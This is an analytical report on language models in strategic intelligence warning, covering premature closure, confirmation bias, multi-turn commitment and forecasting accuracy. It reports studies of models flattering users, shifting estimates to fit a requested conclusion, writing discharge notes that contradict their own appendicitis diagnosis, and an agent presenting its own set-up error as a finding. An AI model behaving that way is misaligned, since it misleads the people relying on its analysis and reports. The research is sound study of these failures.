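A false story does the most damage when the assessor has stopped looking for alternatives. Tests on medical questions, number puzzles, data analysis and programming suggest that language models are prone to stopping too early (premature closure), but none of these tests used intelligence reports. The failures have different causes, so a remedy for one may not fix the others.

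### Three ways to close early

An assessor can fail to think of the right explanation, look only for evidence that fits a favoured one, or explain away the evidence that doesn't fit. All three can happen in the border case, where State B's analysts initially assign probabilities of 0.70 to an exercise, 0.20 to a bluff and 0.10 to an attack, and then hear about the field hospitals and blood.

Suppose they never consider an attack. They assign 78% to an exercise and 22% to a bluff, then update these to 64% and 36% after learning of the hospitals. Bayes' rule can't add a hypothesis that nobody listed, however strongly the evidence favours it. The only clue that an explanation is missing is that the hospitals were improbable under both of the listed ones, which is a good reason to look for another.

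Analysts who look only for confirming evidence may list an attack as a possible explanation but never test it. They might ask for more satellite photographs of troops, which would look much the same before an exercise, a bluff or an attack. Israeli intelligence made a similar mistake in 1973 when it took quiet Egyptian airfields as a sign of peace.

Explaining evidence away is harder to catch, because the analysts have seen the evidence and can explain it. Suppose they are convinced that State A is holding an exercise. When they hear about the hospitals, they decide that the exercise must be unusually realistic and raise the probability of seeing hospitals in an exercise from 0.05 to 0.50. The products for exercise, bluff and attack are then 0.35, 0.02 and 0.06, which add up to 0.43. The probability of an attack is 0.06 ÷ 0.43, or about 14%.

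| How the analysts treat the hospitals and blood | Exercise | Bluff | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimates | 30% | 17% | 52% |
| Attack missing from the list | 64% | 36% | |
| Recast as a realistic exercise | 81% | 5% | 14% |

The new interpretation could be correct, since armies do sometimes practise treating casualties. But the analysts originally thought that only one exercise in twenty would include field hospitals, so a "realistic exercise" started with a probability of 0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035. Because it fits the evidence perfectly, its weight stays at 0.035, which is the figure the original calculation already used for an exercise. The analysts need independent evidence to raise that figure, such as records of earlier exercises. If State A has held ten and none included hospitals, a 0.50 chance of hospitals in each exercise would give that record a probability of about one in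 a thousand.

The error also grows as more signs appear. Suppose there are two more independent signs, each with the same probabilities as the hospitals. On the original estimates, the three signs together raise the probability of an attack to about 99%. If the analysts explain each one away as they did the hospitals, their estimate ends up at about 20%, and they may feel more confident because they have answered so many objections.

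### Looking for confirmation

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 fitted a hidden rule, and let them test other sets of three. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Someone who guesses "numbers going up by two" and tests 8, 10, 12 gets a yes and learns little. Testing 1, 2, 3 also gets a yes, but this refutes the guess because those numbers go up by one.

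In *Failing to Falsify* (2026), Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues gave language models a similar game with new rules. In each of 45 rounds, a model stated its guess at the rule, proposed three numbers and learned whether they fitted it. The researchers ran 80 games with each of eleven models, counting three twice because they were tested both with and without written-out reasoning.

With the standard instructions, every model proposed more sets that fit its guess than sets that didn't. The ratio of sets that didn't fit to sets that did ranged from 0.14, or about one attempt at refutation for every seven confirming tests, to 0.72. The models found the rule in 6% to 73% of games. In Wason's experiment, the six people whose first announced rule was correct averaged a ratio of 1.79, and the others averaged 0.24.

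The models succeeded more often when they wrote out their reasoning, but they were no more self-critical. The researchers tested three models with and without written-out reasoning. With it, the largest model's success rate rose from 33% to 41%, but its ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14, and the two smaller models changed in the same directions. An analyst who sees pages of careful reasoning therefore can't assume that the model tried to disprove its own explanation.

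A confirming test isn't always a mistake. If the true rule is narrower than the guess, a set that fits the guess can still break the rule and show that the guess is wrong. Jhaveri and colleagues mostly used broad rules, for which confirming tests are least useful. In their second game, models had to work out which objects switched on a machine, and the ratios were higher, from 0.34 to 1.00, so the size of the bias depends on the task. In both games, the model could run any test it liked and get a truthful answer. An intelligence service can't count on either, because it has few satellites to spare and State A may be staging what they photograph.

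### When the user has a favourite answer

Analysts usually have a leading hypothesis by the time they consult a model, and their questions often show it. A sycophantic model may then agree with the hypothesis even if the evidence for it is weak. Human raters tend to like answers that match their own views, so training on their preferences can reward agreement. In 2023 Ethan Perez and colleagues found that models trained this way agreed with users' political opinions and factual misconceptions more often than accuracy warranted, and Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found similar behaviour across several model families.

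A sycophantic reply needn't contain anything false. Suppose an analyst asks, "Why would State A bring field hospitals to an exercise?" The question assumes an exercise, and a helpful answer lists reasons such as realism, training for medical staff, or a recent accident. Each may be true of some army. The analyst now has the same interpretation that lowered the probability of an attack from 52% to 14%, and it seems to come from another source even though the analyst's own question assumed it.

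If the model then predicts that no attack is coming, how far the analyst should lower their estimate depends on how much more often the model would predict this when there is no attack than when there is one. Suppose an independent reviewer would predict no attack in 80% of the cases where there is none and 20% of those where there is one. That reviewer's prediction should lower a 52% estimate to about 21%. But if the wording of the question would have led the model to predict no attack in 90% of the peaceful cases and 80% of the others, the estimate should fall only to about 49%.

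Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested whether a user's goal changes a model's conclusions given the same evidence. They simulated five years of prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which merged. After the merger, prices gradually rose by 7% to 10% in three departments and did not change in three others. They gave the data to 14 models and asked them to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger, to show that they do, or to show that they do not. A second version of the data presented the hospitals as shops. The models gave 2,160 responses across the two versions.

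Asking for a rise typically inflated the estimates, and asking for no rise pushed them towards zero. The second effect was especially strong for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4, which were among the newest models in the test. The models that were most accurate under the neutral request often shifted the most.

Allen and Peterson suggest that a more capable analyst notices more defensible ways to do the analysis, and so has more freedom to choose one that suits the user. In their data, for example, the true average rise was about 4.2% by the end of the period, but a standard method that averages over all departments and months gives 1.8%. An analyst has even more freedom when estimating how likely an exercise is to include field hospitals, because nobody can look up that probability.

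"Show that" could reasonably mean "argue that", in which case the models did as they were asked. Allen and Peterson reply that a helpful model might present its findings sympathetically but should not change its estimate. That seems right when the user will treat the estimate as a finding. Their claim that capability itself makes models less stable is weaker. Newer models were more accurate and easier to sway, but developers had also changed many other things about them. The test also provides little evidence about subtler cues, such as which report an analyst mentions first.

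### Committing before all the evidence arrives

Bayes' rule gives the same result whatever order the evidence comes in, so an assessor who gets border reports over a week should reach the same estimate as one who reads them all at the end.

Language models don't reliably do this. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. One arithmetic problem began with only "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" The simulated user later revealed how many snowballs Jay needed, how fast he made them and how fast they melted.

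Across six programming and writing tasks, the 15 models scored 39% lower on average when they got the instruction in parts than when they got it all at once. (The paper's introduction gives a smaller fall, from 90% to 65%.) The models' best runs were only slightly worse, but the gap between their best and worst runs grew a lot. The models filled in missing details with assumptions, proposed complete answers too soon, and kept relying on those answers after learning more. They averaged 30.9 in conversations where they first tried to answer early, compared with 64.4 where they waited until late. Some of that difference may exist because models answered early on problems they had misunderstood anyway.

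Researchers do not fully agree on why models commit early. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) describes early guessing as a rational strategy for a model whose training rewarded helpfulness and often penalised evasive replies. On this view, models fail mainly because they misread what the user wants, and more reasoning ability wouldn't fix that. *Found in Conversation* (2026) gives this view some support. Training five small models, partly to hold back mid-conversation, largely closed the gap between their performance on instructions given gradually and instructions given all at once. Although the tests used only about 100 instructions per task, early commitment looks more like a tendency that developers can change than a fixed limit.

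Withholding judgment is a good policy in these experiments because the missing information always arrives. State B's analysts don't know which report will be the last before an attack, and they may have to issue a warning before it arrives. They need a model that gives a provisional estimate early and actually revises it in response to later reports.

Agents that work alone for days can get stuck too, even with regular feedback. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Papailiopoulos (2026) found that separate runs of the same research agent on the same task often levelled off at very different scores, and that considerable extra computing didn't close the gaps. One remedy was to copy the agent at intervals into several versions that kept its files but lost its conversation, then continue from whichever did best. Over 13 tasks, this beat a single long run by 66% and the best of several separate runs by 44%,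 with the same computing budget. The old conversation may therefore help keep an agent near its early ideas. But the method also depends on picking the best version at each stage, and nobody can score a forecast about State A until State A acts.

Even the most capable recent models can settle on a wrong explanation in research. In November 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the group's standard for its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

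Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe a wrong explanation that GPT-6 Astra gave in a round of tests published the month before. It was running a pilot experiment on other models and had set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return any answer. It treated these failures as a key finding about what those models could do, although it had all the information it needed to discover the flaw in its own set-up. An intelligence service could make the same error if a source went silent because of a broken transmitter and a model read the silence as a change in the adversary's plans.

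### Diagnosing on too little evidence

Doctors also have to infer a hidden cause from incomplete signs, and settling on a diagnosis too early, known as premature closure, is a recognised source of error in medicine. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested five models for it. In one test, they removed the correct option from 250 medical exam questions and told the models they could decline to answer. In another, they counted how often a model in 861 ordinary health conversations gave specific guidance when it should have asked for more information, expressed doubt or sent the patient to a doctor. They also used 191 questions that physicians had written to provoke unsafe answers.

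| Model | Answered an exam question with no right option | Answered inappropriately in ordinary conversations | Answered inappropriately when provoked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% | 21% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% | 25% | 59% |
| Grok 3 | 75% | 24% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 34% | 77% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% | 45% | 91% |

Claude Opus 4.7 was the worst of the five on the exam questions and the best on the provocative ones, so a model's record on one kind of test does not reliably predict its behaviour on another. Instructions encouraging the models to abstain when unsure lowered the average rate on the exam questions from about 70% to 48%, which is still high.

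The conversations with missing information are the most relevant to strategic surprise. When a question lacked important context but contained no sign of danger, the models answered prematurely 81% of the time on average, compared with 19% when there were signs of an emergency. An adversary preparing a surprise attack tries to hide signs of danger by making its build-up look like last year's exercise.

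Models can also follow a request that contradicts their own diagnosis. In one of the provocative questions, a five-year-old had clear signs of appendicitis, and the user asked for notes sending the child home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 complied, in some responses even while naming appendicitis as the leading diagnosis. Similarly, an official who asks a model to describe the build-up as an exercise might get a document that does so and mentions a possible attack only in passing.

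Handler and colleagues define premature closure more broadly than intelligence researchers do. They counted one response against Grok 3 because it gave a patient with unexplained hand tremors a detailed list of possible causes and some interim advice before recommending a follow-up. That response answered too soon, but it didn't settle on one explanation. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) draws this distinction, noting that a model can have low confidence in a diagnosis and still give one because its training favours responding. Better calibration wouldn't stop it from doing so. Handler and colleagues also used language models to grade the responses in the conversations, and they had no doctors answer the same questions for comparison.

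*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) gives examples of errors by models that could order tests before deciding. Kimi K2 Thinking diagnosed septic shock from pneumonia without requesting any blood work. The patient had acute leukaemia, which a routine blood count would have pointed to. Another model noted that a patient's dark brown skin lesions were unusual for Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer that typically looks violet, and listed lymphoma as a possibility. It still kept sarcoma as its leading diagnosis, giving too little weight to the contrary evidence it had identified. The evaluators chose these cases as illustrations, so they can't show how common such errors are.

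### Would asking several models help?

If one model has settled on an explanation too early, an obvious response is to ask others. Whether this helps depends on how often the models make the same mistakes. Suppose the estimated probability of an attack is 52%, and three independent reviewers, each as reliable as the one described earlier, all say that no attack is coming. The estimate should then fall below 2%. If the reviewers are instead three models that would always give the same answer, their agreement provides no more evidence than one review, and the estimate should fall only to 21%.

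Different models' errors overlap a good deal. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If models picked wrong answers at random on questions with four options, they would agree a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies developed them. The same year, Liwei Jiang and colleagues found that different models often give strikingly similar replies to open-ended requests, such as a request for hypotheses about State A's intentions.

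One likely reason language models settle on an explanation too early is that they share a preference for the usual one. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* notes that a model may systematically favour common diagnoses over other plausible ones. Most military build-ups are exercises, so models trained on much the same history will presumably all favour that explanation. It is a reasonable starting point, but asking a fourth model won't help if it expects an exercise for the same reason as the first three.

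Voting can increase the error rate even when models' errors are independent. If five models each answer an unanswerable question 70% of the time, about the average that Handler and colleagues found on exam questions, a majority will answer it 84% of the time. Treating a single refusal as a reason to look again would work better, because all five would answer only 17% of the time. Shared errors would raise that figure, and analysts would also face more false alarms.

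People may disagree more usefully than language models do. Allen and Peterson cite a 2018 project in which 29 teams of researchers analysed the same data to answer the same question. Their estimates ranged from a slight negative effect to one that nearly tripled the odds of the outcome. Nobody knew the right answer, and some of this variation was error. But a reader who saw all 29 results would at least have known that the question was open.

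### Listing alternatives and changing course

Models do have advantages over a hurried analyst. They can propose a dozen explanations for a troop movement in less than a minute, including unlikely ones that an analyst might be embarrassed to suggest. Grok 3's long list of causes for the hand tremors was a poor response to a patient, but a similar list could help an analyst who had thought only of a military exercise. Settling on an explanation too early also doesn't always make models worse than people overall. Handler and colleagues cite recent studies in which advanced models outperformed doctors on several diagnostic tasks, including real emergency cases.

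Some reasoning models also abandon wrong guesses. In the number game, Gemini 2.5 Pro found the rule in 73% of games. Its successful games took about eleven rounds on average, so it often revised its first idea before finding the rule. In Wason's experiment, 21 of the 29 people (72%) eventually found the rule, though the comparison is rough because the rules and time limits were different. Prompts that psychologists developed for people also made the reasoning models test their guesses more critically.

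In the game, though, a model that tested the right numbers got a clear yes or no, which could rule out a wrong guess. Evidence about intent is rarely that clear, so it is easier to explain away. A model can add an attack to the analysts' list of possible explanations within seconds and, when they ask about the field hospitals, give them five good reasons to dismiss that possibility.

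## Do language models judge adversaries better or worse than human analysts?

An analyst working alone can also explain away a field hospital as part of an exercise. A model's errors are a reason not to use it only if the people it would assist or replace make fewer or less harmful errors. *LLMs to Fill the Void*, a student policy memo by Bokhari, lists Pearl Harbor, the Korean War, the Iranian revolution and the attacks of September 2001 as reasons for US agencies to forecast with language models. But we can't infer how often analysts are wrong from a list of famous failures.

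On public forecasting questions, the best AI systems now do about as well as the best human forecasters. No published study seems to have given language models and intelligence analysts the same questions. A good average score, whether from a model or a person, is also weak evidence of an ability to predict surprise attacks.

### How accurate are intelligence analysts?

Researchers usually measure accuracy with the Brier score (the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better), averaged over all the questions. For a forecast of 80%:

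- if the event happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04;
- if it doesn't, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

The best evidence on analysts comes from *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014). Mandel and Barnes took 1,514 forecasts with numerical probabilities from the reports one intelligence unit wrote between 2005 and 2011, and had experts determine what happened. One forecast, for example, gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. The analysts' average score was 0.074, and 94% of their forecasts were on the right side of 50%.

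That is a good result, because someone who gave the events' overall frequency as every forecast would have scored 0.240. Leaving out forecasts with ambiguous outcomes or vague wording such as "could" made the analysts look slightly more accurate, but including either group would have raised the score only to 0.090 or 0.097.

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On events after the models' training, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192 (lower is better), while giving every question the same probability would have scored about 0.216. The Claude models' error was therefore at most 15% lower than a constant forecaster's, compared with about 69% lower for the analysts. This comparison mostly shows how much information matters, because the analysts had classified reports and wrote about subjects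 they knew, while the models saw only the question and couldn't search for news.

Other evidence is less favourable to analysts. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) describes a US government forecasting tournament that began in 2010. The winner, the Good Judgment Project, trained volunteers, put them in teams and combined their forecasts. It reportedly beat professional analysts with access to classified information. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, compared intelligence reports with the market's forecasts of the same events. The reports mostly expressed likelihood in words, so readers had to infer the probabilities. But *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (2019) argues that such a market may attract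 the analysts who are best at numerical forecasting, and that analysts who write reports face much more pressure to account for their judgements.

### Models against the best human forecasters

Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute compares them with AI systems on ForecastBench, a test with questions about future events. Some questions come from prediction platforms, and software generates the others from data series on subjects such as share prices and armed conflict.

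In late 2025 the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 and the superforecasters scored 0.081, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* In July 2026 the institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from the superforecasters. One of them, built by Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the questions from prediction platforms. It breaks a question into parts, searches for news and combines several models' forecasts.

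Parity is less certain than it sounds, because the superforecasters last took part in 2024. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, an earlier post by the institute, acknowledges that the superforecasters and the latest models had answered no questions in common. The institute adjusts for question difficulty, but it admits that this becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment, which employs many superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that the AI systems are being compared with superforecasters' past performance. The objection is sound, although the company has a commercial interest in making it.

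Another weakness of the questions from prediction platforms is that forecasters receive the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked 527 human and AI forecasters in August 2026 and found that 442 scored worse than that price. None beat it after allowing for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Much of a good score on these questions may therefore come from staying close to the price, and an analyst judging a secret plan usually has no such price to start from.

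A tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus doesn't rely on an old human baseline, because people and AI systems (bots) answered the same questions in the same months. In Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, ten professional forecasters faced a team of the ten best bots on 99 questions in early 2026. For a yes-or-no question, the bots' score is 100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability), where each probability is the one that team gave to the actual outcome. The bots averaged −1.25, roughly what they would get by giving the true outcome 49.4% whenever the professionals gave it 50%. In the second quarter of 2025 they averaged −20, which corresponds to 41% against 50%.

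The remaining gap is too small to distinguish from luck, but nine of the ten professionals still individually beat every bot. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) reports that in another contest, the spring Metaculus Cup, people took the first two places and a bot came third. It suggests that bots may be slightly better at finance and people slightly better at everything else.

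These results suggest that, on questions that can be answered from public information, an agency has little reason to assume that its analysts are more accurate than a good AI system. They do not establish that models beat analysts. Superforecasters beat analysts in one comparison and models matched superforecasters in another, but the two comparisons used different questions, and the first is more than a decade old.

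### Geopolitical questions on their own

Overall scores combine questions about wars and elections with questions about car sales and the weather. Li and colleagues report geopolitics separately, but they had only 34 geopolitical questions from after the models' training, and only 28 usable answers from Sonnet 4.6.

| Model | Geopolitics | All questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.102 | 0.183 |
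| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.138 | 0.189 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.143 | 0.210 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.147 | 0.186 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.149 | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.229 | 0.192 |

Five of the six models did better on geopolitics than overall, but that doesn't necessarily mean they understood it better. If 5 of the 34 events happened, forecasting 15% for every question would score about 0.125 and beat every model except Opus 4.1. The ranking is also fragile. The gap between the two Opus models amounts to about 4.3 points of squared error across the 34 questions, so five confident mistakes could account for all of it.

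With all subjects combined, heavily traded questions became harder than obscure ones for every Claude model once the events fell after its training. The average correlation between the models' errors also rose, from 0.42 to 0.62. A surprise attack is both very prominent and very new, so several models may well miss it together.

Other studies also find that models' accuracy varies by subject, but they don't agree on how. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, all the models did better on politics and governance than on economics and finance. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that giving models recent news improved their forecasts in some fields and worsened them in others, partly because they gave too much weight to rumours and the latest reports, both of which an adversary can supply.

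According to Astral Codex Ten, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They think people are already close to the limit that chance sets on accuracy. The results so far are consistent with this, since AI systems have caught up with the best forecasters without clearly passing them. Matching human accuracy would still be valuable if it cost much less. Astral Codex Ten describes a forecast that cost $8 and took five minutes, and at that price an agency could reassess every tense border daily.

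### Why a good average can miss a surprise attack

Suppose 1 in 50 military build-ups ends in an attack. A forecaster who ignores the evidence and always gives a 2% chance of attack gets a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0004 on each build-up that doesn't end in an attack, and 0.9604 on the one that does. The average over all 50 is 0.0196, which is still far better than the 0.074 of the analysts Mandel and Barnes studied, since lower scores are better.

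Another forecaster, who can partly tell which build-ups are dangerous, gives a 20% chance of attack for ten of the 100, including the two that end in attacks, and 1% for the rest. As in the earlier example, mobilising causes 1 unit of loss and prevents 20 if an attack comes, so it is worthwhile when the chance of attack is above 5%.

| | Always says 2% | Says 20% ten times, otherwise 1% |
|---|---|---|
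| Score when an attack comes | 0.9604 | 0.64 |
| Average score over 100 build-ups | 0.0196 | 0.0161 |
| Times the state mobilises | 0 | 10 |
| Net loss prevented | 0 | 30 units |

The second forecaster prevents both disasters and raises eight false alarms, but the two forecasters' average scores differ by only 0.0035. The gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters was almost six times as large. Metaculus's logarithmic score would separate these two forecasters more sharply, because a forecaster who gave a 2% chance instead of 20% to an attack that then happened would score 230 points lower. But this matters only if the test includes an attack, and with 34 build-ups there is a 50% chance that none ends in one.

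An adjustment that improves forecasts on average can remove a warning. Mandel and Barnes found that their analysts were underconfident, and that moving the forecasts towards 0% or 100% made them better calibrated. The version they designed for the unit's own scale changes every 10% to 0%. This works well for a set of events of which either about 40% or about 60% happened, judging by the constant forecaster's score. In the border case, it would change a 10% chance of attack, which justifies mobilising, to 0%.

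Forecasting prompts can push in the same direction. Metaculus told its own bots that "good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo outcome". The advice is sensible for a tournament in which 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved as no. The Foreign Office official who was wrong only twice used roughly the same method.

Tournaments also give forecasters the questions, whereas an intelligence service has to come up with its own. Before anyone can ask whether Egypt will attack across the Suez Canal by a certain date, someone must have thought of that possibility, which Israel had difficulty taking seriously in 1973. Astral Codex Ten expresses trust in AI forecasters on ordinary questions about elections and wars, but much less on events unlike those in their tests.

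Backtests ask models about past events as if they were still in the future, so the answer can leak in, either because the model read about the event in training or because a search returns a page written afterwards. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a system that slightly beat the superforecasters' median in a backtest, 0.108 to 0.111, with leaks in 1.65% of its search results. At that rate, a system that reads 50 results per question would retrieve at least one leak for about 56% of questions, if leaks are spread at random. ForecastBench and Metaculus avoid this problem by asking about future events.

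Finally, an adversary, unlike a hurricane, might change its behavior in response to a forecast. State A can buy access to a commercial model, describe its planned build-up and adjust the plan until the model classifies it as an exercise. None of the tournaments tests for this. The nearest evidence is Payne's war game, in which models predicted that an opponent's restraint would continue and missed its escalation at the deadline.

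### Has AI warned of real attacks?

The best-known claim comes from Anshu Roy, founder of the Silicon Valley company Rhombus Power, who says that its Guardian platform helped his team warn of Russia's invasion of Ukraine months in advance. Guardian searches satellite images, commercial records and other data for unusual activity. In The National's *Did AI predict the Wagner rebellion?* (2023), Roy says the system identified strategic locations that were "glowing particularly hot" and then examined the purchases of people there.

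The method is plausible, and long-term purchases near a base could be diagnostic evidence. But the account comes from Roy, who sells the product. It includes no copy of the warning, no probability, and no count of the places where equally strong signals appeared and nothing happened. There doesn't seem to be a public forecast, recorded in advance, that outsiders could check. American intelligence also forecast the invasion, so even a documented success wouldn't show that Guardian outperformed analysts. Nor would it tell us much about language models, since Roy mainly describes anomaly detection.

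The National's other example is weaker. Conflict Forecast, an academic project that analyses news articles, recorded a surge in Russian media discussion of military activity in April 2023. After the Wagner mercenary group mutinied two months later, one of the project's researchers said the surge might have been a sign of it. The project also estimates that about 90% of conflicts begin within two years of an earlier one in the same country. A system can therefore do well by flagging countries that have recently been at war, even if it misses the new wars that surprise people.

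A chatbot named the right day for the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in 2026. Çıtak (2026), in *xAI's Grok accurately predicts Feb 28 US-Israel strikes on Iran*, reports that the Jerusalem Post asked four models for a date and published the answers on 25 February. Grok said 28 February, ChatGPT 3 March, Gemini 4–6 March and Claude 7 or 8 March. These answers cover seven of the eleven days from 26 February to 8 March, so if the strikes had been equally likely on each of those days, there was a 64% chance that at least one model would be right. The newspaper also asked only when the strikes would happen, not whether they would, which is usually harder to predict.

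### The case for AI in strategic warning

The most developed case for language models comes from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, and a security centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute. In *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) argue that analysts are short of time, can read only a fraction of the available material and may cling to their existing ideas. SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024) says that people who collate evidence by hand are likely to miss an item that contradicts their main argument. A model can hold far more of the evidence at once.

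Balakrishnan and colleagues say that no current system reliably predicts geopolitical crises. They recommend using AI mainly to track signs of risk and to work out what might follow a shock, which they compare to mapping the dry wood and predicting the path of a forest fire without knowing when somebody will strike the match. Analysts would compare the models' outputs with other sources rather than treat them as finished intelligence.

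Their plan calls for data on tens of thousands of past conflicts, including what leaders believed and how they reasoned, but most existing collections contain only dozens or hundreds of cases. Weather forecasters can learn about cyclones from ordinary storms, but more data on military exercises won't necessarily help to predict an invasion, because someone has to decide to turn an exercise into one. Their claim that generative AI is less susceptible to human cognitive biases also seems too generous, since models readily adopt a user's favoured explanation or predict that people will act on calculation.

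Better detection could make matters worse if understanding doesn't keep up. RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026) raises this danger in connection with China's 2024 exercises around Taiwan. A system that reports every ship within minutes gives a government more to react to and less time to work out what the ships are for.

Skeptics of the case for AI usually reply that satellites and software can find troops, but only a person close to the leader can reveal what the leader wants. Balakrishnan and colleagues accept much of this. They list the decisions of individuals as one of the two main obstacles, and note that intentions are hard to deduce even from good classified intelligence. The CIA's experience with Vladimir Putin supports them. According to the Taipei Times (2026), the agency learned a great deal about his plans for Ukraine but never established when he decided to invade.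 Some of its analysts later concluded that he most likely decided in the first half of 2020, long before the invasion force assembled.

This is an argument for recruiting spies more than for preferring human analysts, because a model can read a spy's report too. If the source is good, the report may be clear enough that either a model or an analyst would reach the right answer. It is harder to judge whether to believe the source, and forecasting tournaments don't test how well a model would do this, because they rely on public information.

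## Does fluent writing make analysts check less?

An agency that lets a language model draft assessments relies on its analysts to catch the model's mistakes. Clear, confident prose might make them less likely to check. The proposed explanation is that text that is easy to read feels truer, readers become more confident in it, and confident readers check less. Psychologists have good evidence for the first step, some for the second and little for the third, and they have mostly tested students and the general public rather than intelligence analysts. The evidence is stronger for a simpler worry, that people often accept a model's wrong answers and struggle to tell them from right ones.

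### Easy reading and judged truth

In 1999 the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people true and false statements in colours that were easy or hard to read. According to *Processing of veracity cues*, people judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easy-to-read ones true more often than that, whether or not they were true. Wording can have a similar effect. The review *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* describes an experiment in which people rated rhyming sayings, such as "woes unite foes", as more accurate than versions with the same meaning that didn't rhyme, such as "woes unite enemies".

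Most research on fluency and truth concerns repetition, because people process a statement more easily when they have seen it before. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for publication bias, it found that repetition raised judged truth by 0.37 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a repeated statement would be rated higher than a new one in about 60% of comparisons, instead of 50%. According to *That's just like, your opinion, man*, the effect occurs even when people know that the statement is wrong.

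An analyst may read the same claim, such as "State A is conducting an exercise", in a model's summary, its draft and its reply to a follow-up question. By the third time, the claim may seem well established, although no new evidence has arrived.

*Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* gives one explanation, which is that people notice how easy a claim feels but not why, and treat the feeling as a sign of truth. This can be reasonable, since a coherent argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one. Smooth prose about a foreign army also used to be some evidence that its author had studied that army, but it is much weaker evidence when the author may be a language model.

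*Illusory implications* describes a rival explanation from the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, in which people believe any idea they entertain and have to "unbelieve" it afterwards. If Gilbert is right, a clumsy draft might mislead analysts almost as much as a polished one, because they would still read the model's conclusion before reaching their own.

### Does confidence reduce checking?

If people think less carefully when text is easy to read, they should make fewer mistakes when it is hard to read. In 2007 Adam Alter and colleagues gave 40 students puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and the students who read them in a hard-to-read font solved more. In 2015 Andrew Meyer and colleagues pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect. Fonts are a crude test, since faint type may not make anyone doubt what the text claims, but the failure to repeat the result matters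 because it was some of the best-known evidence that fluency changes how carefully people think.

In a 2025 survey, Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues collected 936 examples of generative AI use at work from 319 knowledge workers. People who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking about it, while people who were more confident in their own ability reported more. This fits the idea that confidence in AI reduces checking, but the workers were describing their own thinking, which people do unreliably. They may also have trusted the AI most on easy tasks that needed little thought.

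Even if all three steps are real, their combined effect could be small. Suppose that easier reading raises judged truth by 0.37 standard deviations, that each standard deviation of judged truth raises confidence by 0.5, and that each standard deviation of confidence cuts checking by 0.3. Easier reading would then reduce checking by 0.37 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 0.06 standard deviations, which is too little to notice in a single analyst. The last two figures are invented, but the effect shrinks at every step unless confidence and checking respond very strongly.

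### Length, confident wording and conversation

A chatbot's reply is usually fluent, long, confident and polite all at once, so it is hard to know which quality persuades people. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists experiments in which researchers tried to separate some of these qualities by varying the AI's expressions of doubt, explanations, sources or politeness.

The clearest evidence on length comes from *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). In this study, 301 people in the United States estimated the probability that a model's answers to exam or trivia questions were correct. For 179 of them, the researchers varied both the model's stated confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and whether it gave a long explanation, a short one or none. With GPT-3.5, for example,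 the typical long explanation had 115 words and the typical short one 34.

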